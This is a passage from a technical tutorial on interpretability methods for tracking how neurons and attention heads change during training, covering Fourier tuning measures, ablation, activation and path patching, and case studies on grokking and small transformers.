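3. Summarize each neuron's tuning (the pattern of inputs to which it responds) by a measure that does not depend on the overall size of its activations.
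4. Ablate neurons singly and in groups to measure their importance, and record the loss and the margin as well as accuracy.
5. Compare tuning and importance between checkpoints, and repeat everything on negative controls at the same training steps.

The simplest way to compare a neuron's tuning at two checkpoints is to correlate its activations across the same inputs. If its activations on four inputs are 0, 1, 0 and 3 at the earlier checkpoint and 0, 2, 0 and 6 at the later one, the correlation is 1, because only the strength of its responses has changed. If the later activations are 3, 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is −0.67, and the neuron now responds to different inputs.

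| Tuning | Importance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| changes | rises | the neuron has taken on a new role |
| stays the same | rises | the network relies more on a role the neuron already had |
| stays the same | falls | other parts do the work, or the network no longer needs it |
| changes | stays near zero | the neuron has drifted without affecting the answers |

### Activation tables for modular addition

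Modular addition has so few possible inputs that the fixed set can contain all of them. With a modulus of 97, each neuron gives a 97 × 97 table of activations, with a row for each a and a column for each b. The 512 tables from one checkpoint take up about 19 megabytes, over 20 times as much as the weights, so storing only the weights and recomputing the tables when needed saves space.

In a neuron that belongs to the Fourier solution (addition by turning around a circle), the table rises and falls regularly with a and b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform measures this regularity by writing the table as a sum of waves. The waves are perpendicular to one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the table. For a frequency k, with w = 2πk/P as before, eight waves belong together: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb) and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b, such as cos(wa)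 cos(wb). The neuron's variance share at k is

share = (variance of the eight waves at k) / (variance of the whole table)

and the frequency with the largest share is the neuron's own frequency.

Even an ideal ReLU neuron does not reach a share of 100%. If its input is cos(wa) + cos(wb) and the modulus is large, the variance of its activations splits up as follows.

| Wave | Share of variance |
|---|---|
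| cos(wa) and cos(wb) | 74% |
| cos(w(a+b)) | 11% |
| cos(w(a−b)) | 11% |
| waves at multiples of the frequency | 4% |

The first three rows belong to the eight waves, so their share is about 96%. But the answer depends only on cos(w(a+b)), which accounts for 11%. The other waves have to cancel out when the network adds up many neurons.

Nanda and colleagues set the threshold at 85%, and 433 of the 512 neurons passed. To test these neurons, they replaced their activations with the fitted waves. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the waves in a + b, the loss fell by 77%, as expected if the other waves add nothing useful. The neurons also wrote to the output at the same frequency they responded to. For the 44 neurons with frequency 14, the columns of W_L consisted almost entirely of the cosine and sine of frequency 14.

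The figure of 433 is from the end of training. To find when neurons became part of the solution, a researcher can calculate the shares at every checkpoint and count the neurons above 85%. The count depends on whether each neuron's frequency is chosen again at every checkpoint or fixed at its final value. Choosing it again inflates the early shares, because even an untrained neuron has a best frequency among the 48 available, so the shares at step 0 serve as the baseline. Fixing the frequency avoids this but misses neurons that switched frequency. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. These measures cannot detect a different mechanism that the network used only temporarily.

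### Removing neurons one at a time and in groups

Ablation can set a neuron's activation to zero or to its average over the inputs. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so its average is usually above zero. Setting the activation to zero also removes this constant, which later parts of the network may rely on. Setting it to the average keeps the constant and removes only the information about which input is present.

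Removing neurons one at a time understates their importance when many do the same job. The 433 neurons share five frequencies, or about 87 neurons per frequency, so removing one takes away roughly 1% of the signal at its frequency. A more informative test removes all the neurons with one frequency, then all the neurons with no clear frequency, and compares each result with removing a random group of the same size.

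Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, removed neurons from networks that had both learned a rule and memorized exceptions to it. They trained a network with one layer of squaring neurons on half of all the sums for modular addition, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularization, the network memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly all the unseen sums right. Some of its neurons had periodic weights and the rest had irregular ones. Removing the most irregular neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrong answers but left test accuracy high, and removing the most periodic first did the reverse. Because each order of removal spared one ability, general damage from losing neurons cannot explain the result.

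Regularizing with weight decay or dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) replaced most irregular neurons with periodic ones. Regularizing with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, left the irregular neurons in place but gave them small factors. A researcher who measured only tuning would miss that the network had largely stopped using these neurons.

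### Sparse and dense subnetworks

The number of neurons a network needs can change abruptly. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied this in a network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions. The network had 1,000 examples from which to learn those positions, and it grokked.

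At each checkpoint, Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them from the smallest upwards to find the smallest remaining set that left every prediction unchanged. This set, which they call the active subnetwork, shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy rose, and in five runs it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons are enough to calculate the product of three numbers that are each 1 or −1, with one neuron for each combination of values. They also constructed a version with six neurons, and they suspect that the network uses something like one of these two solutions. A solution with four neurons exists, but none of the five runs reached it.

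Merrill and colleagues then traced the final subnetwork back through training. Its neurons had about the same average weight as the others until slightly before the transition, when their weights grew rapidly and those of most other neurons decayed. The subnetwork alone could reproduce the full network's test predictions only after the transition, while the remaining neurons lost that ability. They describe grokking as a competition in which a sparse subnetwork displaces a dense one, and they think the growth in weights probably causes the switch. Their evidence is the timing, since they did not test whether the switch still happens when the selected neurons are kept from growing.

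The criterion requires preserving only the sign of the output, so the count may have dropped partly because the margins grew. The same can happen when counting singular directions by accuracy.

The sparse account also does not apply directly to the modular-addition transformer, where most neurons take part in the solution. That network is sparse in the number of frequencies it uses, which a count of active neurons would not show.

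The dense subnetwork may also do more than look up memorized answers. Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. Before grokking, test accuracy on addition was above chance and matched the fraction of test sums a + b that a network could answer by looking up b + a in its training set. Test accuracy on division, where swapping a and b changes the answer, was near zero. Some early test accuracy in modular addition can therefore come from neurons that treat a + b and b + a alike, without any periodic tuning.

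### The Fourier inverse participation ratio

The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, measures periodicity from the weights alone and is therefore cheap to compute at every checkpoint. In the simpler network that Mehendale and Chopra trained, each unit has a separate weight for each of the 97 possible values of a. Taking the Fourier transform of these weights and scaling the magnitudes ŵ₀, ŵ₁, …, ŵ₉₆ so that their squares add up to 1 gives

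IPR = ŵ₀⁴ + ŵ₁⁴ + … + ŵ₉₆⁴

The network's Fourier IPR is the average of its units' scores. A unit tuned to a single frequency f scores 1/2 because a cosine at that frequency appears in the transform at both f and 97 − f, with half of the sum of squares at each. Unstructured weights score about 0.02–0.03.

| Weights of a unit | IPR |
|---|---|
| one cosine | 0.50 |
| an ideal square wave | about 0.33 |
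| two cosines of equal size | 0.25 |
| five cosines of equal size | 0.10 |
| unstructured | 0.02–0.03 |
| the same weight for all 97 numbers | 1 |

The square wave matters because ReLU networks can learn weights that approximate it. A unit with square-wave weights is perfectly periodic but cannot score 1/2. The last row is misleading because a unit that ignores *a* completely gets the highest score. Subtracting the average weight before scoring prevents this.

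The IPR looked like a promising early sign of grokking. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) linked the onset of grokking to a sharp increase in the IPR's growth rate, and Doshi and colleagues found that the average IPR rises throughout training in a network that groks. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether this rise could predict the onset without using test accuracy. They computed the IPR's mean and standard deviation over a window at the start of training, then triggered an alarm at the first later step where the IPR exceeded that mean by three standard deviations. For the transformer, they measured the IPR of the embedding.

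| Network | Baseline window (steps) | Alarm before the onset | Alarm in runs that never grok | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler network | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| Simpler network | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Simpler network | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Transformer | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| Transformer | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
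| Transformer | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |

The last transformer row has only nine runs because the others grokked within the baseline window. The alarm seems perfect only if the controls are ignored, since it also went off in all five networks trained on random labels and all seven transformers that memorized without grokking. The lead in the simpler network is also an artefact. The alarm goes off almost as soon as the baseline window ends, so lengthening the window shortens the lead by exactly the same amount.

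A rise in the IPR therefore cannot be evidence that a network is about to generalize, or even that it has found a rule. Periodic units still matter in networks that do generalize, since ablation shows that their solutions depend on these units. The test covers only the first clear rise in the IPR, so it does not show whether the level the IPR eventually reaches distinguishes the two groups.

The false alarms may have more than one cause. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network trained on only some of the sums first learns a distorted Fourier solution that overfits the training set. This could explain why the IPR rises in transformers that never grok. It cannot explain the false alarms in networks trained on random labels, which have no rule to distort. In those networks, the IPR may vary so little during the baseline window that a small drift crosses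 the threshold.

The IPR does not distinguish grokking from ordinary learning either. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports a mean IPR of 0.43 for a network that grokked modular addition and 0.53 for one that learned it steadily.

Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold on the simpler network. Only one, the size of the gradient with a 5,000-step window, gave an early alarm in every successful run and no alarms in the controls. With a 2,500-step window, the same measure gave a false alarm in all five controls. Because they tried so many combinations, they treat the one success as exploratory.

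### Periodic neurons in networks that fail

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found well-tuned neurons in networks that give almost no correct answers. Swaroop trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using 15 seeds, and replaced between 0% and 30% of the training labels with wrong ones. With clean labels, the neurons split clearly into a periodic and an irregular group, and silencing the irregular ones changed test accuracy by 0.0004 on average. The periodic neurons' input weights were close to square waves.

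A periodic neuron also needs the right phase (the position of its peak) to contribute to the answer. Suppose its weights for a peak at phase φ_a and its weights for b at phase φ_b. The ReLU mixes the two waves and produces, among other terms, cos(w(a+b) − φ_a − φ_b). The neuron supports the correct answer c = a + b only if its output weights follow cos(wc − φ_out) with

φ_out = φ_a + φ_b

The periodic neurons satisfied this relation almost exactly at every level of label noise, although there were fewer of them at higher levels. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves with the same frequency and phases.

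| Wrong training labels | Test accuracy, trained network | Test accuracy, ideal waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

At 30% noise, the trained network does worse than guessing, but the frequencies and phases in its weights are enough to solve the task. The procedure also recovered substantial accuracy from checkpoints saved when the networks had just memorized their training data. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network has already partly encoded.

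Rebuilding the weights also removes the irregular structure and gives every neuron the same strength, so it shows that the weights contain the information but not that the trained network uses it. The periodic neurons in the failing networks would have passed any test of tuning, and only the trained network's accuracy shows that they do not determine its answers. In a milder case, the embedding of Nanda and colleagues' transformer contains six strong frequencies, but the later parts make significant use of only five.

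### Where single neurons mislead

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features of the input. If half of a neuron's variance comes from frequency 14 and half from frequency 35, its largest share is 50%, so the 85% threshold excludes it even though all its activity belongs to the Fourier solution. Such mixing is more likely when a network has to represent more features than it has neurons. A transformer with 512 neurons and five frequencies has enough neurons to represent each frequency separately, but language models represent far more features. One response is to analyze learned features instead of neurons. These features are directions that a separate model finds in the activations.

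A network's structure can also be spread so widely that no single neuron shows it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 weights and a hidden size of 16 on addition modulo 7 and modulo 10. The embeddings contained no clean Fourier features. The logit of the correct answer, taken over all pairs (a, b), showed periodic structure, and networks in which this structure was concentrated on one frequency tended to generalize better. Across 42 networks for each modulus, the correlation between this concentration and test accuracy was 0.37 for modulus 7 and 0.65 for modulus 10. This measurement detects a periodic computation but does not locate it in any part of the network.

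Dead neurons output zero on every input. Their variance share and their correlation between checkpoints are undefined because both involve dividing by zero. They need to be counted separately, since a neuron that dies has changed more than any other. In modular addition, a neuron that outputs zero on all 9,409 input pairs is dead, but in a language model, a neuron that outputs zero on the fixed input set may still activate on other inputs.

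The size of a ReLU neuron's activations has no meaning on its own, because doubling its incoming weights doubles its output and halving its outgoing weights cancels this. For example, a neuron with incoming weights of size 3 and outgoing weights of size 2 is equivalent to one with sizes 6 and 1. Ranking neurons by incoming weights alone, as Merrill and colleagues did, can therefore produce different rankings for equivalent networks. Weight decay tends to bring the two sizes closer together but does not guarantee it at every checkpoint. Multiplying the standard deviation of a neuron's activations by the size of its outgoing weights gives a measure that rescaling does not affect.

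Neurons with the same number in different seeds don't necessarily correspond, because reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights leaves its output unchanged. Researchers can instead compare seeds by the distribution of variance shares, or match neurons by the correlation of their activations.

### Correlated neurons in an image classifier

Outside arithmetic, there is usually no known wave to fit, so researchers look at how the activations relate to one another. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, trained a three-layer fully connected network to recognize handwritten digits. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons, which for 400 neurons means 79,800 pairs. They then linked the pairs whose correlation exceeded a threshold to form what they call a neuronal correlation graph.

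Neurons became correlated within about 10 training steps and formed a large connected graph by about step 100. In small networks, this graph then shrank to a more compact one by the final step, around 200,000. The average number of links per neuron and two other measures of the graph peaked at nearly the same time for thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0, so the transition doesn't depend on a particular threshold. A higher learning rate made the transition come earlier, and the batch size had little effect.

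Liu and Wang interpret this as a phase transition in the physicist's sense, citing how several measures grow with the number of neurons, M. One of these, the overall strength of the correlations, reportedly grows as M^(3/2) at the transition. They measure it as the square root of the sum of squared correlations, which cannot exceed M because the matrix has M² entries, each at most 1 in magnitude. Growth as M^(3/2) can therefore hold only over a limited range of sizes, unless they normalize the measure differently. The transition also fades in larger networks, where connectivity is highest at the end of training.

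The peak near step 100 occurs while the loss drops from above 2.2 to below 0.4, so it marks the network's first learning rather than a late change such as grokking. A few neurons have many more links in the graph than the rest, which makes them candidates for closer study. But two neurons can be correlated because the same inputs drive both, even if neither affects the other or the answer.

### Three transitions in language models

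Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, applied activation analysis to four language models with about 7 billion weights each, using 18 to 28 public checkpoints per model. They ran three kinds of test on the neurons' activations and the models' answers:

- They gave each checkpoint written descriptions of film scenes and fitted a linear model that predicted, from the neurons' activations, the brain activity of six people who had watched the films in a scanner.
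- They fitted a linear model that predicted each neuron's activation on multiple-choice questions from which option was correct.
- They measured the models' accuracy on the same questions.

| Training tokens | Question accuracy | Match with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| about 1–10 billion | rises suddenly | rises |
| about 10–300 billion | stagnates | falls |
| above about 300 billion | rises sharply | rises slightly |

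They also correlated the activations of one model, OLMo-2, between checkpoints, using the procedure above. Activations were similar within each of the three periods and changed substantially from one period to the next, even from the second to the third, when the match with brain activity hardly changed. A researcher using only the brain data would have underestimated that change.

The comparison of individual neurons covers three points in the third period of OLMo-2's training, at 302 billion, 1.26 trillion and 3.90 trillion tokens. In later layers, neurons increasingly tracked the correct option. Largely the same neurons did so on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and ARC, a set of science questions, with a correlation of 0.864 between their scores on the two tests. Scores on either test had a correlation of only about 0.03 with scores on a test of common sense. Nakagi and colleagues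 see this as evidence that some neurons specialize in particular tasks. However, the linear model uses only which option is correct, so a neuron that signals the position or label of the chosen option would also score well. Nakagi and colleagues list answer format as one possible reason for the differences between tasks. Ablating the high-scoring neurons would test whether the answers depend on them.

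A control comparing input languages supports the general pattern. The three periods appeared only when the input was in a language the model had learned well, so OLMo-2 showed them in English but not in Japanese. However, Nakagi and colleagues focused on the layers that changed most between checkpoints, although neighbouring layers gave similar results. "Transition" also has a looser meaning here than in the small transformers. The third period covers more than 90% of OLMo-2's training, and it looks abrupt partly because the plots use a logarithmic scale for training tokens. The first rise is hard to date because only one of the four models has public checkpoints from before 1 billion tokens.

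## Tracing circuits through attention heads by ablation and patching

Attention heads, like neurons, keep the same position in the network from one checkpoint to the next, so a researcher can follow a head through training. But what a head does depends on what earlier heads have written to the residual stream. Its role can change while its own matrices stay the same, because an earlier head begins to write something it can read. A study of heads therefore has to measure how each head behaves, whether the model's output depends on it, and which other parts of the model it depends on.

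### Head scores

A head score measures how closely a head follows one known pattern. The previous-token score is the average attention weight that each token gives to the token just before it. The induction score uses a sequence of L random tokens followed by an exact repeat. From position i in the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, which is at position i − L + 1:

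induction score = average of A(i, i − L + 1) over all positions i in the repeat

Here A(i, j) is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. In the sequence A B C D A B C D, L is 4, and the second C, at position 7, should attend to the first D, at position 4. If the four weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current position and all earlier ones would score about 0.014 when L is 50.

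Attention scores describe only where a head looks. To see what it does with the token it finds, multiply its output-value matrix by the embedding and the unembedding:

W_U W_O W_V W_E

This gives a table with one row and one column per token. Each diagonal entry measures how much attending to a token raises that token's own logit. A head with a positive diagonal copies the tokens it attends to, while a head with a negative diagonal makes them less likely. Two heads with identical attention scores can have opposite diagonals.

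All these scores require the researcher to name a pattern first. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, instead identified patterns by removing heads. They trained a two-layer transformer without neurons, with eight heads per layer and about 3 million weights, on ordinary text. For each head, they selected the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsened most when they removed it, then sorted these tokens into patterns such as repeated sequences, closing brackets and set phrases. They found two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one head that attends to the current token. The other 11 mainly predict multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

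Repeating this at steps 8,500 and 50,000 showed that some heads had changed roles. One first-layer head completed words such as "transactions" at the earlier checkpoint and helped to match brackets at the later one. The task of predicting "ago" after a span of time moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer head. These labels are approximate because automatic sorting classified only about a quarter of the first-layer bracket head's tokens as bracket patterns, and Wang and colleagues inspected the rest by hand.

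### Three ways to ablate a head

Ablation can replace a head's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on a randomly chosen input (resampling). If a head writes 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 along some direction for four inputs, zero ablation changes these values by 1.8 to 2.2, replacing them with their average changes them by at most 0.2, and resampling among the four inputs changes them by at most 0.4.

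| Replacement | Value inserted | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 4.02 |
| mean | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| resampled | one of the four values | 0.04 |

As with neurons, nearly all of the change under zero ablation comes from removing the constant part of the head's output. Mean ablation avoids this, but it can insert a value that the head never produces. For example, if a head always writes either (1, 0) or (0, 1), its average is (0.5, 0.5). Resampling inserts an output that the head produced on another input, but that output can carry misleading information from that input.

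Wang and colleagues applied zero, mean and resampling ablation to every head throughout training and got similar curves for nearly all of them. The clearest exception was a second-layer head whose importance peaked at the boundary between two stages of training, but only under zero ablation. Someone using zero ablation alone might have reported a transition in that head. Resampling separated the types of head best, but the practical differences were small, so they used mean ablation for the rest of their analysis.

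Researchers should remove heads with similar scores together as well as one at a time because, as with neurons that share a frequency, the remaining heads may compensate for a missing one. In larger models, other parts can also partly compensate.

### Activation patching

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing what information it carries. Activation patching tests for that information by copying an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another.

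1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and have different answers. For example, the clean input could be "Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Q Ivo", which asks for the word paired with Ivo, and the corrupted input could end in "Q Mara" instead. The answers are "cedar" and "amber".
2. Run the network on both inputs, store the internal values and record one output measure, such as the logit of "cedar" minus the logit of "amber".
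3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one head's output at one position with its output from the clean run.
4. Calculate the normalized effect:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean output. The effect can fall below 0 or above 1, since a patch can push the output in the wrong direction or too far.

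Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, answers a different question. Suppose the answer depends on two heads.

| The answer needs | Clean output of one head in the corrupted run | Corrupted output of one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| both heads | restores nothing | destroys the answer |
| either head | restores the answer | destroys nothing |

A network can move from one row to the other during training, for example when a second head learns a job that only one head did before. A researcher who patches in only one direction could interpret this as a head gaining or losing its role.

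### Small gaps before a transition

Normalized effects are unreliable before a transition because the network's outputs for the two inputs are nearly the same. The denominator is therefore close to zero, and small random differences produce large effects. In the table, the measure is the difference between two logits, and the last column shows the range if the patched output is uncertain by ±0.05.

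| Checkpoint | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Unnormalized effect | Normalized effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the transition | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| after the transition | 8 | −4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0.596 to 0.604 |

The head seems equally important at both checkpoints, but at the earlier one the patch moved the output by 0.06, which may be noise. A plot of normalized effects over training would suggest that the circuit existed long before the behaviour.

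The remedy is to report the unnormalized effect (patched minus corrupted output) alongside the normalized one, together with the clean and corrupted outputs at every checkpoint. When averaging over prompts, it is safer to average the numerators and denominators separately and then divide, because a few prompts with nearly equal clean and corrupted outputs can dominate an average of ratios. Where the average gap between clean and corrupted outputs is no larger than its variation across prompts, it is better to leave the normalized effect out of the plot.

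The unnormalized effect can also mislead, because it grows with the network's logits. If the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs doubles from 6 to 12 and a head's effect doubles from 3.6 to 7.2, the head still accounts for 60% of the gap, so its normalized effect is unchanged.

### Tracing the connections between heads

Patching a head's output affects every later part that reads it. To test a single connection, or edge, the researcher changes only what one receiving part reads. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so a sender's contribution can be swapped without touching the others:

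patched input = corrupted input + (sender's clean output − sender's corrupted output)

The receiver computes its output from the patched input, while every other part still reads the original residual stream. A head has separate query, key and value inputs, so each can be patched separately. In the induction circuit, the most important edge runs from the previous-token head to the induction head's key input.

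Wang and colleagues used an ablation version of this method, called path patching, on a second-layer head that closes brackets. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, saved the bracket head's output, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. This intervention began to raise the loss on nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, when the first-layer heads were taking on their supporting role. On simple parentheses, it affected the loss for a while during training but had little effect by the end. Ablating the bracket head itself could not show this difference in how much it relied on the first-layer heads.

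Elhage and colleagues had already proposed a way to estimate connections from the weights alone. To measure how strongly a later head's keys read what an earlier head writes, compute

‖W_QᵀW_K · W_O W_V‖ / ( ‖W_QᵀW_K‖ ‖W_O W_V‖ )

where the first pair of matrices belongs to the later head, the second to the earlier head, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the two heads used unrelated directions, the score would be about 1/√d, where d is the width of the residual stream. That is 0.06 for the 256 dimensions in Wang and colleagues' model. In that model, the scores between the multigram heads of the two layers began to rise at about the time the induction heads formed, while their scores with the induction heads began to fall. A score like this shows that one head could read another, but only patching shows whether the output depends on it.

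Exact edge patching needs one run per edge. Two layers of eight heads have 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 edges between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 28,512, and a study of training must repeat the test at every checkpoint. A gradient approximation, often called attribution patching, estimates all of them at once:

effect of an edge ≈ (sender's clean output − sender's corrupted output) · g

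Here g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiver's input in the corrupted run. The estimate requires only one run on each input and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients in training.

The approximation assumes that the output changes in proportion to the input, but softmax flattens out when attention concentrates on one token. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, the correct one scores s higher than the other, and a patch changes s from its corrupted to its clean value.

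| s in the corrupted and clean runs | True change in attention weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| −4 and 4 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

If a head's attention sharpens during a transition, the gradient-based estimate of an edge's effect can fall while the real effect rises, making the edge seem to weaken as the circuit forms. Averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs reduces this error. It also helps to use the estimate only to shortlist edges, including any that rank high at just one checkpoint, and then to patch every shortlisted edge exactly at every checkpoint.

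### One formation window, several heads

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Wang and colleagues later measured individual heads in a two-layer model and found that previous-token heads developed first. Induction heads followed, starting around step 8,500, or about 0.9 billion tokens at 102,400 tokens per step. The number of tokens at which induction heads form therefore differs between training setups, so it can't be used to predict when they will form in a new model.

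The two induction heads also formed several thousand steps apart. Wang and colleagues separated the two events by removing one head at a time and tracking the in-context learning score of the remaining network. The score of the intact network combines both events. In four training runs with different seeds, two networks ended with two induction heads and two with only one, so a single fall in the score can reflect one event or several.

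### The copying role in a retrieval task

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* tracks attention heads epoch by epoch. It is an unreviewed report on a personal website, so its figures should be treated with more caution than those in published papers. The author trained transformers with two layers and two heads per layer on prompts like the one with Mara and Ivo above, using 16 names and 16 words whose pairings changed from prompt to prompt. Each head was scored on routing (attending to the right place) and copying (passing on the information there). In a first run, the network learned most of the task within a few epochs.

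| Epoch | Validation accuracy | Highest routing score | Highest copy score | Best copying head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.77 | layer 1, head 0 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | layer 1, head 0 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 | layer 1, head 0 |
| 26 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.91 | layer 2, head 1 |
| 28 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | layer 2, head 1 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | layer 2, head 1 |

Layer 2, head 1 was the best routing head throughout. Its score rose with accuracy, while the copy score was already high when most of the network's answers were still wrong. This suggests that the network could copy a word before it could reliably find the right one.

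The copying role passed from layer 1 to layer 2 at epoch 26, when the layer-2 head's score overtook the layer-1 head's. The layer-2 head may have improved gradually, since it could have scored as high as 0.82 at epoch 25. Plotting the scores of all four heads over training would show whether it did. The layer-1 head remained important after losing the role. Removing it from the final network lowered accuracy by 0.67, while removing the layer-2 head lowered it by 0.53. The layer-1 head presumably supplies something that the layer-2 head needs, and edge patching could test this.

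The author then trained six networks for 150 epochs each. Three trained first on prompts with two pairs and then on prompts with three pairs, and the other three trained on three pairs from the start. All six finished with at least 99.9% validation accuracy. The table shows the first epoch at which accuracy reached 0.9 and at which each score reached 0.85.

| Training prompts | Seed | Accuracy | Copy score | Routing score |
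|---|---|---|---|---|
| two pairs, then three | 0 | 28 | 31 | 114 |
| two pairs, then three | 1 | 15 | 36 | 31 |
| two pairs, then three | 2 | 37 | 62 | never |
| three pairs | 0 | 12 | 93 | 122 |
| three pairs | 1 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| three pairs | 2 | 20 | 17 | 131 |

The routing score crossed its threshold as early as epoch 17 and as late as epoch 131, and the order of the three events also varied. In four of the six runs, the routing score crossed its threshold well after accuracy reached 0.9, or never crossed it. The late crossings probably mark when a mechanism that already worked became clean enough to pass the test.

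Two features of the method make these dates less exact than they look. After epoch 30, the author saved only 24 checkpoints per run, with growing gaps between them, so epochs 114, 122 and 131 are probably three successive checkpoints. A score also counts only if it is at least 0.75 on every kind of test prompt. This condition, rather than the 0.85 threshold, seems to have ruled out the run that never crossed, which ended with a routing score of 0.92. Moving the main threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 did not change the routing dates.

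The negative control was a similar transformer trained to predict the next word of a single short story. It memorized the training passages but reached a final test accuracy of under 3%, and none of its head scores rose convincingly. The scores therefore do not rise in every network that memorizes. Because the control was smaller and had a different task, it is a weaker comparison than a network that fails on the retrieval task itself.

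Each role usually stayed in the same layer across seeds, but which of that layer's two heads filled it varied. In all six networks, the best routing and copying heads were in layer 2, and in five of them the head whose removal did the most damage was in layer 1. The author acknowledges that the consistent placement by layer could reflect the architecture, since a network with only four heads has few places to put a two-step computation.

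Head scores may also miss part of the circuit. The author used probes to try to read the position of the matching pair from the network's activations. No probe reached the threshold in any run, but a separate test of whether the network uses this position succeeded in four of the six. The matching step therefore seems to involve several parts of the network at once.

### Heads that divide the work in list sorting

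Heads can also reorganize after the network has learned its task. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads and no neurons to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The input is the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list so far, and the network predicts the next number. A head does this by attending to the smallest number in the unsorted list that is larger than the last one sorted, and copying it.

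In the first hundred or so steps, the loss fell steeply and both heads began to copy. For a while, both copied many of the same numbers. The heads then split the vocabulary, with each copying separate blocks of numbers. This is visible in their output-value tables, where each head's diagonal is positive only for its own blocks. The loss fell again during the split, but much less than at the start.

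The outcome depended on the training data. In the standard lists, adjacent numbers in sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals favoured lists with smaller gaps, averaging 2.2, the blocks of one head shrank until its diagonal turned negative across the whole vocabulary. That head slightly suppressed the numbers that both heads attended to, while the other head copied every number. Because the two heads had similar attention patterns, a score based on attention alone would have classified them as the same type.

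Removing the suppressing head by mean ablation did not affect accuracy and raised the loss only slightly, so the complete reversal of this head's role had little effect on the behaviour. The ablation also made the network's predictions less certain. The head apparently makes correct answers more confident here, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested that such heads reduce overconfidence.

Urdshals and Urdshals continued training each network on the other's data. The network that had divided the vocabulary switched to suppression, but the suppressing network did not switch to dividing the vocabulary. The heads' roles therefore depend on the order in which a network sees its data, so they may differ between checkpoints from two runs that end on the same data.

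In a variant without layer normalization, the combined rank of the query-key and output-value tables dropped considerably while the network still sorted only 20% of cases correctly. Weight decay caused the drop. As in the grokking networks, a low rank in the heads' matrices was therefore not a sign of a finished circuit.

### Heads that converge and then diverge

Attention heads can also change in relation to one another. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained transformers with four layers of eight heads on addition modulo 97. For each pair of heads in a layer, Verma calculated the cosine similarity of their attention weights over a set of inputs, then averaged over pairs and layers. The network already calculates the attention weights, so measuring every ten steps added only about 3% to the training time.

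Near grokking, the average similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995. Later it fell to 0.88 while test accuracy stayed near its maximum.

These similarities have a high baseline because attention weights are never negative and one of the three rows of every attention pattern is identical in all heads from the start. That row belongs to the first token, which can attend only to itself because tokens in this network cannot attend to later ones. This helps to explain why the similarity begins at 0.93. The similarity in a network without any structure would be a better reference than 0, and the range from 0.88 to 0.995 is wider than it looks.

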